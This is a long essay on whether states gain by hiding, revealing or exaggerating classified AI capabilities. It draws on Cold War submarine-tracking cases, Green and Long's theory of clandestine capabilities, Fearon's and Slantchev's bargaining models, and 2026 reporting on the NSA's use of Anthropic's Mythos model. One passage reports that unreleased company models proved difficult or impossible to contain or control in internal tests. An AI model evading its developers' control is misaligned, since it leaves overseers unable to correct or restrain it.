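# Whether states with secret AI programs gain more by hiding, showing or exaggerating what they have

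## The choice facing a state with a secret AI program

Governments keep some military and intelligence capabilities secret, display others to discourage attack, and sometimes claim more than they have. They now face the same choice over artificial intelligence (AI). A state may use AI to break into foreign computer networks, sort intercepted messages or plan military operations. Anything it can do with AI is a classified AI capability if it keeps the capability's existence, performance or methods legally secret. Whether the state gains more by hiding, showing or exaggerating such a capability depends on what the capability is for, who is watching, and whether anyone would believe an announcement.

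Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* contains the best-known version of the problem. The Soviet Union has secretly built a Doomsday Machine that will automatically destroy all life on earth after an American nuclear attack. A rogue American general then orders an attack. When the Soviet ambassador reveals the machine, another general, Buck Turgidson, dismisses the story as a Communist trick, and Dr. Strangelove complains that the machine is pointless if the Soviets keep it secret. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), by the political scientists Green and Long, draws on both the secrecy and Turgidson's disbelief. The Americans learn of the machine too late for the knowledge to restrain them, and they have no particular reason to believe it exists. The fictional machine would have worked just as well after an announcement, but many real capabilities lose much or all of their effect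 once the adversary knows of them. Green and Long's theory of clandestine capabilities starts from this difference.

Something close to the film happened in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. John LaMonica, a US Air Force major, describes it in *Invisible Stop Signs*, a 2021 paper for the Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies (CSDS). American ships used practice depth charges and hand grenades to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried a 15-kiloton nuclear torpedo. The US Navy assumed it had no nuclear weapons, because submarines of that class normally carried none and the Soviet military had loaded the torpedo in strict secrecy. The captain announced that he would ready the torpedo, and a senior officer aboard talked him out of it. Using his own judgment, LaMonica scores the torpedo's secrecy as very high and its deterrent value as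 none. The Navy was trying to signal to the submarine, not sink it, so the case is better evidence that secrecy can nearly cause an accident than that openness can stop a planned attack.

Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, described the Pentagon's approach in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." According to the NZ Herald, he was answering a question about whether the Pentagon needed to prepare for robot warfare. The Pentagon had just revealed, for example, the Strategic Capabilities Office, which had worked mostly out of view since 2012. Work said other items in the budget stayed hidden in case deterrence failed. His statement doesn't settle whether to reveal or conceal a capability that would serve both purposes, as AI tools for attacking computer networks seem to.

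### The basic terms

Deterrence means keeping an adversary from acting by making it expect to lose more than it gains. If a government shows that its AI systems can trace a cyberattack and strike back within minutes, a rival may decide that attacking is not worth it. Because deterrence depends on what the rival believes, it gives a state reasons both to show and to hide its capabilities. LaMonica, following the political scientist Robert Jervis, observes that a state wants its adversary to understand its strength but not to design around it.

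Private information is what a state knows about its own strength or aims that others cannot directly observe. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. This process will create private information, because American officials and the developers with whom they share results will know the scores, while foreign governments will have to guess them.

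Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without giving anything up, whether it is true or false. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wrote in its AI strategy that the military must build on its "lead over our adversaries" (Department of War, 2026). The department could have written this even if it were behind, though the lead may well be real.

A costly signal is an act that a weaker or less determined state would find too expensive or risky to copy. For example, a government could build a data center with 100,000 advanced AI chips where satellites can photograph it, and a state without the money or the chips could not do the same. The building would prove only that the state has compute, meaning the chips and processing that train and run AI systems. What runs inside would remain private information. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*,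 a political science paper, explains why a state might still go to this expense: a party cannot credibly share what it privately knows when others know it has reason to misstate it, and this failure can end in war.

Under a declaration regime, states agree to report their own holdings or activities to each other or to an international body. An AI version might oblige each member to report every data center above a certain size. Members would then want to verify the declarations by inspection, remote observation or technical measurement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists methods including visits to suspect sites, infrared satellite images and the records of firms that supply data centers. It also says that inspectors would struggle to find a data center that has strong security and is under water or otherwise hidden.

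### Options and audiences

A state with a classified AI capability has five broad options. It can hide the capability or show it. It can exaggerate, leading others to believe the capability is larger, better or closer to use than it is, as Soviet leaders did with their missiles during the American "missile gap" scare. It can understate, admitting to a program while letting others think it is slow, small or purely defensive. Or it can choose strategic ambiguity, deliberately leaving others unsure whether it has the capability.

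A state can combine hiding, showing and exaggerating, because it can treat a capability's existence, its performance and how it works differently. Selective disclosure is the usual name for revealing chosen facts about a capability, most often its effects, while hiding how it works. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken treats what to reveal, how and when as decisions that shape a long competition between great powers, and uses American bombers and stealth aircraft as cases.

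The choice is harder because several audiences watch at once. A dispute in Washington in the summer of 2026 shows most of these audiences. An executive order that June called for a voluntary framework under which AI developers would let the government examine powerful models before release. On August 4, officials told a group of firms that they would not publish the finished framework. At the same meeting, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), they said they would hold a public event to promote it. The framework is a set of rules and not a weapon, but states with secret AI programs have the same wish to hide something and take credit for it.

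Allies wanted to know whether they would get access to American models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that nobody outside the process could tell whether any foreign government would count as a "trusted partner" with early access. In September, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed a report that the White House wanted to secure American systems before the two companies shared their models with partners. An ally kept waiting has less time to prepare its own defenses and may wonder what else it isn't being told.

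At home, more than 25 organizations from left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for evaluating AI models. They argued that secrecy favored the largest firms, which had seen the rules, over smaller developers, which mostly had not (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). A legislature and a public have to pay for secret programs and answer for them, but they can't judge the cost or danger of programs they can't see.

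A state hopes to deter or surprise its adversaries, but it can also frighten them too much. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers what happens if the United States acquires AI that outperforms humans at most or all cognitive tasks well before anyone else. Foreign governments might fear that Washington would use this advantage to threaten their countries' survival. That fear would give them a motive for preventive attack, meaning an attack or sabotage to stop a rival before its new capability is ready. The leading state therefore has a reason to look weaker than it is.

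A declaration is of little use to treaty inspectors if it omits secret programs, but including them may give every other member of the treaty a list of targets.

A state cannot easily tell different audiences different things about its program, because each can hear what the others are told. A boast that wins money from a legislature also reaches the rival, who may speed up its own program. Declaring modest capabilities to inspectors weakens a threat the government has made to an adversary. This is an inference from the interests involved, and the Washington dispute illustrates only part of it.

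### What is publicly known in late 2026

The most direct official evidence of secret American AI work is a passage in the strategy that the Department of War issued on January 9, 2026. The public text names seven projects. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Project Grant, is supposed to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results", a phrase the strategy does not explain. The department also orders faster work on "special initiatives outlined in classified annexes", including one distributed separately. It has therefore disclosed that secret AI initiatives exist, but not their number, purpose or success.

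Five months later the President signed a broader directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He ordered another classified annex within 90 days, allowed agencies to develop AI internally where commercial products do not suit a mission, and called for a plan to commission high-security computing facilities for advanced AI. These are instructions, so they do not prove that the facilities exist.

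Both documents also suggest that most government users were working with older models than ordinary customers had. In the memorandum, the President orders faster purchasing so that national security staff no longer have weaker AI models than the public can get. In the strategy, the department wants soldiers to have new commercial models within 30 days of public release. A small secret program could still be far ahead, but on this evidence the secrets are more likely to be what agencies do with commercial models: the data they add, the targets they choose and the methods they find.

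In August 2026, current and former officials described tests of Anthropic's Mythos model to gauge its potential for hacking into highly protected foreign networks. Their account appears in *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a newspaper report republished by the trade site ChinaTechNews. According to the report, the Pentagon, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) have spent billions on AI, for weapons that need less human control and for testing the security of military networks and nuclear codes. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has compared AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons". A rival can infer from this remark that he rates the technology highly, but can learn almost nothing about what his agency can do with it.

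Some of the safety arrangements are also secret. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described the administration as working with AI companies on secret safety measures, and reported that lawmakers attacked its AI strategy as "ad-hoc". Forlini reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies at the August 4 meeting. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

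These American documents contain no equivalent facts about China or Russia. The public texts of the January strategy, the June order and the June memorandum name neither country. The White House memorandum contains only a general assertion that competitors have continued developing and deploying AI "for military and intelligence purposes". The August newspaper report cites an estimate by American experts that China is six months or less behind in the most advanced models, though probably years behind in making the chips. That estimate covers Chinese AI in general and identifies no classified program. The lack of such facts in American documents is weak evidence about China or Russia, because Chinese or Russian sources may contain more and a well-hidden program would also be missing from the American documents.

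### Secret programs and unreleased models

Companies also keep AI models secret. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on November 24, from more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than those they sell. The models have proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's AI, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and the company showed the result without releasing the model.

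An unreleased model is not necessarily a classified AI capability, and the distinction is clear enough on paper. A company withholds a model for commercial or safety reasons and can reverse that decision. In a state program, officials decide what to withhold, and official secrets law applies to anyone who discloses it.

In the United States, trade secrecy and state secrecy now overlap at several points. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Under the June order, developers may give the government access to a powerful model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, on terms that include nondisclosure. The government can also keep a model off the market. Forlini reports that in June it put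 export controls on two Anthropic models and lifted the controls only after the company had strengthened security. A model can therefore begin as a trade secret, move onto a classified network and go on sale a few weeks later, while what the NSA did with it in between stays classified.

A foreign intelligence service might be wrong to count the companies' best models as American state power, though the assumption would be reasonable. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has warned that the motives of AI companies may diverge from those of their home states, and Anthropic spent much of 2026 in a public feud with the Secretary of War over limits on military use of its models. Because the framework is voluntary, a company may also know things about its model's strength that its own government does not. Accounts of private information usually assume that a state knows what it has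 and only its rivals must guess, but that assumption fits AI less well than it fits missiles.

### The evidence and its gaps

The evidence on which choice benefits a state most is indirect. It includes two formal models, neither of which concerns AI. LaMonica summarizes one by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori, in which states keep their military capabilities secret even though the resulting uncertainty makes war more likely. Sartori told him that models of this sort often favor disclosure, but that hers left out how disclosure helps an opponent counter the weapon, which is a large omission for any clandestine capability. Vicki Bier, Nikhil Dighe and Jun Zhuang modeled defense spending and found that partial secrecy can deter better than either full disclosure or complete secrecy.

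Historical cases show what states actually decided, but the sample is skewed. According to a study of secret weapons in crises, which The Republic of Agora (2024) republished, most states conceal or exaggerate their power, which makes the record uneven. Historians know about exposed bluffs and leaked secrets, but bluffs and secrets that worked to the end are harder to count.

Outsiders can at least count AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the company that owns them. Much of the remaining 4.5 million is probably traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. That would be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The real limit is probably lower, because even a cluster a tenth that size would be hard to conceal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI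 Research* (2026) argues that AI research needs relatively few chips and looks harder to detect than past covert weapons programs, so the limit matters less than it seems to.

The documents and reports from 2026 contain no performance figure for any classified AI system, no record of officials weighing whether to reveal one, and no rival government's private estimate of what the United States has. Cold War historians eventually found all three kinds of evidence in the archives. Until similar records on AI are opened, claims about what a state gains from secrecy have to rely on theoretical models and evidence from older weapons.

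## Capabilities that stop working once they are revealed

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) presents the main theory of when a state should reveal a secret weapon, developing a problem from their essay on the Doomsday Machine. It covers clandestine capabilities, such as a method of disabling a missile through a software flaw, which works only until an engineer on the other side learns of the flaw and fixes it. Green and Long argue that a state in a long peacetime rivalry sometimes gains by revealing such capabilities. Most scholars had assumed that states would always hide them.

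### Uniqueness and responsiveness

Revealing a clandestine capability can bring a political gain. The rival may abandon a plan it now thinks hopeless, or shift money from threatening others to protecting its own forces. But the rival may also find a countermeasure. Green and Long argue that whether the gain outweighs this risk depends largely on two variables, uniqueness and responsiveness. A capability is unique if its owner has no other way to do the same job, whether or not other countries have it too. Responsiveness is the rival's ability to fix the weakness that the capability exploits.

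Long went through the combinations on a podcast, International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021):

| | The rival could fix its weakness quickly | The rival would need a long time |
|---|---|---|
| **The state has no substitute** | Hide it, perhaps forever | Unclear: the state must be sure that the fix will be slow |
| **The state has substitutes** | Unclear: the state would soon lose the capability but could manage without it | Reveal it freely |

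He calls the unclear cases "a little more mixed", and he does not claim that the two variables are the whole story.

The reasoning can be put as a rough formula, which is an illustration and not Green and Long's own. Revealing pays if

G > w × r × (V − S)

Revealing a capability is worthwhile if the political gain, G, exceeds the expected loss, w × r × (V − S). Here w is the chance of a war in which the capability would matter, V is its value in that war, and S is the value of the next-best substitute, so V − S measures uniqueness. The rival's responsiveness, r, is how much disclosure raises the chance that it will have fixed its weakness by then, which is little if it is about to discover the weakness anyway. Suppose the chance of war is 10% and the capability is worth 100. If the substitute is worth 80 and disclosure raises a slow rival's chance of a fix by 30 percentage points, the expected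 loss is 0.6. If the substitute is worth only 10 and disclosure raises a quick rival's chance by 90 points, the expected loss is 8.1. A political gain worth 2 would justify telling the slow rival but not the quick one.

Long says that in a major war, a state simply uses what it has. He sees little value in revealing a capability during a crisis, since a rival that backs down can fix the weakness the capability exploits and reopen the dispute two years later. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, has looked for crises in which disclosure does help. Long expects the largest gains in peacetime, when a state can influence what its rival builds and could cause the rival's navy to lose ten years preparing for the wrong war.

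Few officials can estimate either variable. The Pentagon puts its most sensitive projects into "special access programs", each open to a short list of people. Green and Long reported in 2017 that many players in classified war games learn only that a secret capability exists and will work, which one of them called "magic pixie dust". An official who knows of one program but not of three others that do the same job will think it unique and want to hide it. If so, governments probably hide more than they should according to the theory. Green and Long do not draw this inference, but they propose a single committee with enough staff to see all the programs together.

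### Tracking Soviet missile submarines

Green and Long tested their theory on American efforts to find the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. The early missiles had short ranges, so the submarines had to leave their northern bases and enter the Atlantic between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy listened for them with microphones on the seabed. The microphones exploited a layer of deep water in which sound travels hundreds of miles with little loss, as Long and Green explain in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015). They gave only a rough position, so aircraft and quiet American attack submarines then searched the area. An attack submarine could sometimes follow a Soviet one for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the ones they were trailing. The Soviets made the work easier by sending their Yankee-class submarines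 out on a strict schedule, according to IUSSCAA's *Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS*, a set of extracts about the listening network.

In the 1960s this capability belonged in the "hide it" corner of the table. Long says it gave the United States warning of a major war that it could hardly get any other way, and American officials expected the Soviets to fix the weakness easily once they understood it. The Navy hid it so thoroughly that, according to the Submarine Force Museum's *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part I*, even top secret Navy documents did not mention the trailing operations until the late 1970s.

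By then the Soviets may have known for years. John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, sold them secrets for nearly 20 years before his arrest in 1985. Long says that Walker and his accomplices exposed the tracking, and that the Soviets radically changed their submarine program in response. They built missiles that could reach the United States from waters near home. The first Delta-class submarine went to sea in 1972 with missiles that had a range of 4,210 nautical miles, according to the museum's *Cold War Cat and Mouse Part III*. It did not need to pass the microphones, and Soviet ships and aircraft could protect it in home waters, which were too shallow for sound to carry far.

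It is unclear how much of this change Walker caused. The first Delta sailed only about five years after he began spying, which is little time to design and build a new missile and a submarine to carry it. The Soviets had probably chosen the longer range already, and the exposure may have confirmed that decision more than prompted it. Holmes (2020) argues in *Article Review 145* that the Soviet navy also made the move because it had long preferred to fight defensively and better missiles allowed it to.

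The Americans spent years recovering their ability to track Soviet submarines. They towed long lines of microphones behind ships, laid temporary listening posts near the Soviet patrol areas and picked up Delta submarines as they left port. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that his staff could identify Soviet submarines by hull number. This time the Navy's chiefs described the capability in public, including in testimony to Congress. A former American policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb. Long attributes the openness to the chiefs' confidence that the Soviets would have great trouble building quiet submarines, however much they learned.

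The pattern fits the theory, but one case from one country is weak evidence, and other explanations fit too. Navies also testify to Congress to ask for money. Long judges that the disclosures were "fairly effective", but the policymaker's remark is evidence of what Washington wanted, not of what Moscow concluded. Long and Green's earlier article cites the historian Owen Coté for the view that Soviet behavior showed real concern about the threat and was shaped by information from Walker's spy ring. If so, the documents Walker stole may have persuaded Moscow more than the admirals did.

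The Navy may also have misjudged how quickly the Soviets could respond. In *Navy Says Fleet Code Breached*, a 1985 press report, Admiral Watkins said the Soviets had been "gaining on us" in technology for a decade, perhaps with Walker's help. The National Interest's *Russia Can Thank Its Spies for the Victor III Submarine* connects his spying to a class of Soviet submarines that was much quieter than earlier ones. So the Soviets were already making progress while American officials were telling them they could not catch up. A state that reveals a capability because countering it looks slow is relying on its own estimate of what a rival's engineers can do.

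### Jamming, radio intercepts and stealth

Green and Long briefly contrast three other American cases from the 1980s. One of them, CANOPY WING, was an alleged program to disrupt Soviet military communications, including the control of nuclear forces. According to work by Benjamin Fischer that they cite, the Americans had found a weakness that would let them stop orders from reaching Soviet missiles, submarines and aircraft, and had recorded the voices of Soviet ground controllers so that they could send pilots false instructions in a war. The Soviets could repair the weakness fairly easily and apparently did so, perhaps in the mid-1980s. A state would have strong reason to hide such a program. However, the story comes from East German intelligence sources, so the case illustrates the point but is weak evidence for it.

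After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Flight 007, in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that the United States had intercepted Soviet air defense radio traffic, because it wanted to prove that the Soviets were lying about the attack. Green and Long suggest that the United States lost little by this, because the voice intercepts were useful but hardly unique. Changing procedures and encryption would also have been expensive for the Soviets, and their air defense forces were powerful enough to resist an overhaul. Responsiveness therefore depends partly on bureaucracy, since a rival may know about a weakness and have the technical means to fix it but still leave it alone.

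The Americans avoided much of the trade-off with stealth aircraft by showing what the aircraft could do and disguising how they did it. French intelligence had obtained the Farewell Dossier, which listed much of the Western technology that Soviet spies were after. According to one of the architects of the deception campaign, the Pentagon used such knowledge to feed the Soviets false information about stealth. In 1988 the CIA concluded that what the Soviets knew had helped them anticipate future threats and possibly focus their research, but it had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. The disclosure therefore did some harm. The deception also depended on knowing what the Soviets wanted to find out, and a state cannot count on having that knowledge.

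Mahnken's cases include two stealth aircraft, the F-117 and the B-2. An article in War on the Rocks counts their unveiling as a success against the Soviet Union because such disclosures can make a rival doubt its own weapons and waste money. Neither the CIA's finding nor the deception story shows how much money the Soviets wasted, if any.

### Objections to the theory

Allison and Herzog (2020), in *Correspondence*, a published exchange with Green and Long, raise the risk that disclosure spreads technology. A rival that learns what is possible may build the same thing, and so may countries the disclosure was not aimed at. Green and Long emphasize a different danger, that a rival will develop a countermeasure that destroys the capability. A capability that has been copied still works, but others have it too. Following the logic of their theory, Green and Long could reply that many clandestine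 capabilities are hard to copy because they exploit one rival's particular weakness. The Soviets, for example, would have gained little from copying the American microphones without similar geography. This reply is weaker for software, which works the same way everywhere.

Holmes objects that Green and Long present the choice too starkly, because a state can disclose selectively. A navy might show that it can hit ships at a certain distance without showing how its missile finds them. Green and Long had made much of this point in their 2017 essay, with stealth as the example, but they were less hopeful than Holmes. They expected a rival to disbelieve a bare claim, and said deception might avoid the trade-off "at least temporarily". Holmes is more original on the drawbacks of hiding. A crew that can never practice with a weapon in realistic conditions will use it badly, so a weapon too secret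 to exercise may fail in war.

### Four AI capabilities

The table below extends the theory to AI. Both the extension and the rough response times are inferences. The first capability, finding unknown software flaws, takes up two rows because a state loses far more by disclosing a flaw than by disclosing the model that found it.

| Capability | Does the state have substitutes? | How fast could a rival respond? | What the theory favors |
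|---|---|---|---|
| A particular software flaw | Sometimes | Days to months, by patching | Hide it |
| A model that finds such flaws | Yes, but slower ones | Months, by searching its own code with a similar model | Show its power, hide the targets |
| Locating missiles or submarines from sensor data | Few | Hours to change radio habits, years to build quieter submarines | Hide the clues it uses |
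| A large force of autonomous drones | Yes | Weeks to change tactics, years to match the numbers | Show the force, hide the control software |
| A general model ahead of its rivals | Partly | About six months to catch up | Show results, restrict access |

A software flaw is the clearest example of a clandestine capability. Long notes that the repair may take a few lines of code and an update. Repairs will take longer on networks that nobody can easily switch off, such as those running a power grid, but a state that reveals a flaw should still expect to lose the use of it.

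The tests of Anthropic's Mythos model against protected foreign networks show how much a government can reveal without naming a specific network. The fullest account, an August New York Times report reprinted as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), says that the NSA was using Mythos on an "experimental" basis to test American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The Pentagon had banned Anthropic's products, but a senior official who had recently left the government said that giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament". Axios's *Scoop* (2026) had reported in April that the NSA was using the model. Ferreira's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026) relayed a report that about six Anthropic engineers were working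 inside the agency. It was unclear whether the NSA had used the model in active operations.

A foreign government can therefore learn which agency is looking, with which model and at which countries, but not what the agency found. This differs from stealth, where the Americans showed the effect and hid the method. There is no sign that anyone planned to reveal the tool and keep its results secret. The officials spoke during a quarrel over the ban, and Anthropic, not the government, had announced the model.

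Senator Mark Warner said in June that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the US government's classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours", according to Statement's *Claude Mythos Reportedly Broke Into Nearly All US Classified Systems*. An unnamed official told the Associated Press, more cautiously, that the model had identified vulnerabilities during a test, which is less than breaking in, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Testing such a model on its own networks is in principle a good way for a state to show the model's power, because the test reveals no flaw in a rival's network. But it also shows rivals that the state's own networks are weak, at least until somebody fixes them.

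A rival cannot patch Mythos, but it can run a similar model on its own systems. If China is only about six months behind, it may soon have one. Anthropic had meanwhile given 150 organizations in 15 countries access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. If Mythos finds a flaw in widely used software, someone else may well find and repair it within months, even if the NSA says nothing. A flaw in software that only the Chinese military uses stays secret longer. For widely used software, then, r is small, and hiding a flaw protects less than it seems to. Because such flaws are short-lived, a state also has a reason to use them early.

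Locating missiles and submarines is closer to the Cold War case. AI could help by combining many weak clues from radio, satellites and sonar. According to the New York Times report, the Pentagon's Maven system already analyzes intelligence and suggests targets for airstrikes in the war with Iran. Finding a submarine designed to hide is a much harder problem, and no public evidence shows that AI has solved it.

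How fast a rival could escape detection depends on which clue gives its weapons away. Long and Green write that American intelligence tried to track Soviet mobile missiles partly through their radio messages, which a missile crew can stop sending at once. Iraq's Scud crews communicated by landline and courier in 1991, and about 1,500 American sorties against their launchers produced no confirmed kill. Long and Green think the Iraqi case is a poor guide to nuclear forces, because a government that uses couriers can reach its missiles only slowly and has to tie them to telephone lines or meeting points. A submarine's noise is harder to eliminate, and doing so may take a new class of submarine. The state that owns the AI may not know which clue the system relies on. It then couldn't judge how fast the rival could respond, and the safe choice would be to say nothing.

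Even a claim without details could prompt a rival to change its radio habits, patrol routes and schedules all at once. A system trained on the old patterns would then need new data. The claim could also make the rival fear for its ability to retaliate. The American record suggests that governments hide such methods for a very long time. A declassified NSA history has two pages on the agency's work against Soviet mobile missiles, and the censors removed both. Stefanick (2025) expects the protection of missile submarines to improve faster than the threats to them over the next 20 years. If so, rivals will still be able to counter a breakthrough once it is revealed, and the case for hiding one will stay strong.

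Drones are different because they keep working after the enemy has seen them. A rival can develop jammers or interceptors, but it still has to fight a force of many thousands. No country has much of a monopoly on them, either. In a June 2026 essay, the defense analyst Paul Scharre argues that the United States will not have the kind of lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth, because cheap drones and AI are spreading to smaller states and armed groups. According to the theory, a state should show such a force, and China has done so. Its autonomous drones appeared in a military parade and "set off alarm bells", according to New York Times reporting relayed by the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. The New York Times' *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race* describes Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin together at a parade in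 Beijing in September 2025.

A parade shows aircraft but not the software that flies them. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships looked invincible because they carried their missiles and antennas on deck, while American ships looked unimpressive because their better missiles were hidden in the hull. Spectators at a parade likewise can't see whether a drone can find targets without a radio link. The software is also the part worth hiding, because an enemy who knows what it looks for can fool it by painting, covering or moving equipment. Those changes might take days, whereas building an equal number of drones would take years.

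A general model that is ahead of its rivals is hardly a clandestine capability, because it exploits no particular weakness that a rival could patch. A rival can only catch up, and until it does, showing the lead may bring a political gain. The New York Times reported that some Chinese officials had privately begun to talk about forms of arms control for AI. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, thought they saw "a gap in capability" that might favor the United States. He was describing publicly known commercial models, and a secret model would have had no such effect.

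As Allison and Herzog's objection would suggest, the risk is copying. A rival can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models this way. Distillation requires access to a model's answers, so a government reveals far more by letting companies sell a model than by announcing its test score. A rival can't collect answers from a classified model on a closed network, but it would also have little besides the government's word that the model exists. The June export controls barred all foreign nationals, including some of the engineers who had built it, from using the commercial model Mythos for about two weeks.

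## Hiding strength in a crisis or from a preventive attack

A state that saves a secret weapon for a future war runs the risk that a rival will underestimate it in the meantime. The rival may then start a war, or refuse a settlement, when better information would have dissuaded it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the standard account of this problem. Because war destroys things that both sides value, two states that agreed on how a war would end could settle on roughly that result beforehand and avoid the destruction.

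Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. The first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 10. War is then worth 50 to the first state and 30 to the second, so any peaceful split that gives the first state between 50 and 70 suits both. Now suppose the first state secretly has an AI tool for blinding the other's radar, which raises its chance of winning to 90%. It expects 80 from war and will not settle for less. The second state still believes in the old odds and will not give up more than 70. They fight, although a split of 85 to 15 would have suited both if the second had known about the tool.

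The first state could try to avoid this by telling the second what it has. Fearon argues that this often fails because states want a good deal as well as peace. They exaggerate their strength to deter challenges or win concessions, and conceal it when disclosure would leave them vulnerable, spoil a first strike or make them look like the aggressor. Since every government knows this, talk alone achieves little, and in Fearon's model the rival makes the same demand whatever the other state announces. On July 18, 1914, Germany's foreign secretary wrote that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, and the warning had little effect in Berlin.

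Fearon's example of hidden strength is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance, but only if Japan attacked immediately. Fearon quotes the historian Ian Nish, who suggests that the Japanese army's deliberate secrecy may have caused the Russians' contempt for it. The British, Japan's new allies, judged the army more accurately. Japan could hardly have corrected the Russians without also warning them, which would have put its even odds at risk.

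### A strong state that asks for less

Fearon noted in 1995 that nobody had worked out the theory of concealment, and Slantchev later did much of that work in *Feigning Weakness* (2009). Earlier models mostly treated each side's chance of winning as fixed, so a strong state had no reason to look weak. In Slantchev's model, the chance of winning depends partly on what the rival believes, because a rival that fears a strong opponent prepares for the fight.

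The model has two states. The first knows whether it is strong or weak, but its rival does not. The first state demands a share of whatever is in dispute. If the rival accepts, the crisis ends. If it refuses, the two go to war, but the rival can first arm at a cost k. The table gives the first state's chance of winning in each case, using illustrative numbers.

| | The rival has not armed | The rival has armed |
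|---|---|---|
| **The first state is strong** | sn = 0.8 | sa = 0.5 |
| **The first state is weak** | wn = 0.4 | wa = 0.3 |

Let q be the probability, in the rival's eyes, that it faces a strong state. Arming cuts a strong opponent's chance of winning by sn − sa and a weak opponent's by wn − wa. The rival arms if the average cut is worth more than the cost:

q × (sn − sa) + (1 − q) × (wn − wa) > k

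Solving for q gives the belief above which the rival arms:

q > (k − (wn − wa)) / ((sn − sa) − (wn − wa))

If arming costs 0.2, the threshold is (0.2 − 0.1) / (0.3 − 0.1), or 0.5. A rival will arm if it thinks its opponent is more likely than not to be strong, and otherwise it will save the money. A strong state that keeps the rival's estimate of that probability at or below 0.5 enters any war with an 80% chance of winning instead of 50%.

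A strong state that looks weak gets less in negotiations. Suppose war costs each side a further 0.05. The rival would then concede at most 75% of the prize to a state it knew to be strong, 45% to one it knew to be weak, and 65% to one it thought equally likely to be either. A strong state can prove its strength by demanding 75%, but only if the rival refuses often enough to keep weak states from copying the demand. With these numbers, the rival refuses one time in three, then arms and fights. On average, the strong state does no better from this gamble than from asking for 65% and getting it peacefully, so it sometimes makes the smaller demand that a weak state would make, a tactic Slantchev calls a feint.

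In this example the rival always accepts the smaller demand, so the strong state never uses its surprise. It gets a fair deal without risking a war against a prepared enemy. The situation is more dangerous when the strong state would gain more from war, even against an armed rival, than from the smaller demand. It then asks for little only because the rival may refuse and have to fight unprepared.

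The threshold also explains a result that Slantchev finds surprising. One would expect states to feign weakness more often as surprise becomes more valuable. But if a strong state's chance against an unarmed rival rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the threshold falls from one half to one third. The rival has more to lose by being caught unprepared, so it arms on weaker suspicion, and the feint becomes harder to keep up. Prior suspicion also works against the feint. According to Slantchev's formula, a strong state feigns weakness two thirds of the time if the rival starts out 60% sure that it is strong, but only a quarter of the time if the rival is 80% sure. (A sentence in the manuscript puts this the other way round, but the formula beside it is clear.)

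Slantchev does not discuss AI, but AI seems most likely to change the cost of arming in his model. A government that can defend its networks by running an AI model over its own code may find that cost, k, much lower. If k falls from 0.2 to 0.12, the rival's threshold for arming drops to a one-in-ten chance that its opponent is strong. A state could then gain from feigning weakness only if its rival hardly suspected it of being strong. That might be possible for a particular technique, but much harder for a national lead in AI that officials boast about every month.

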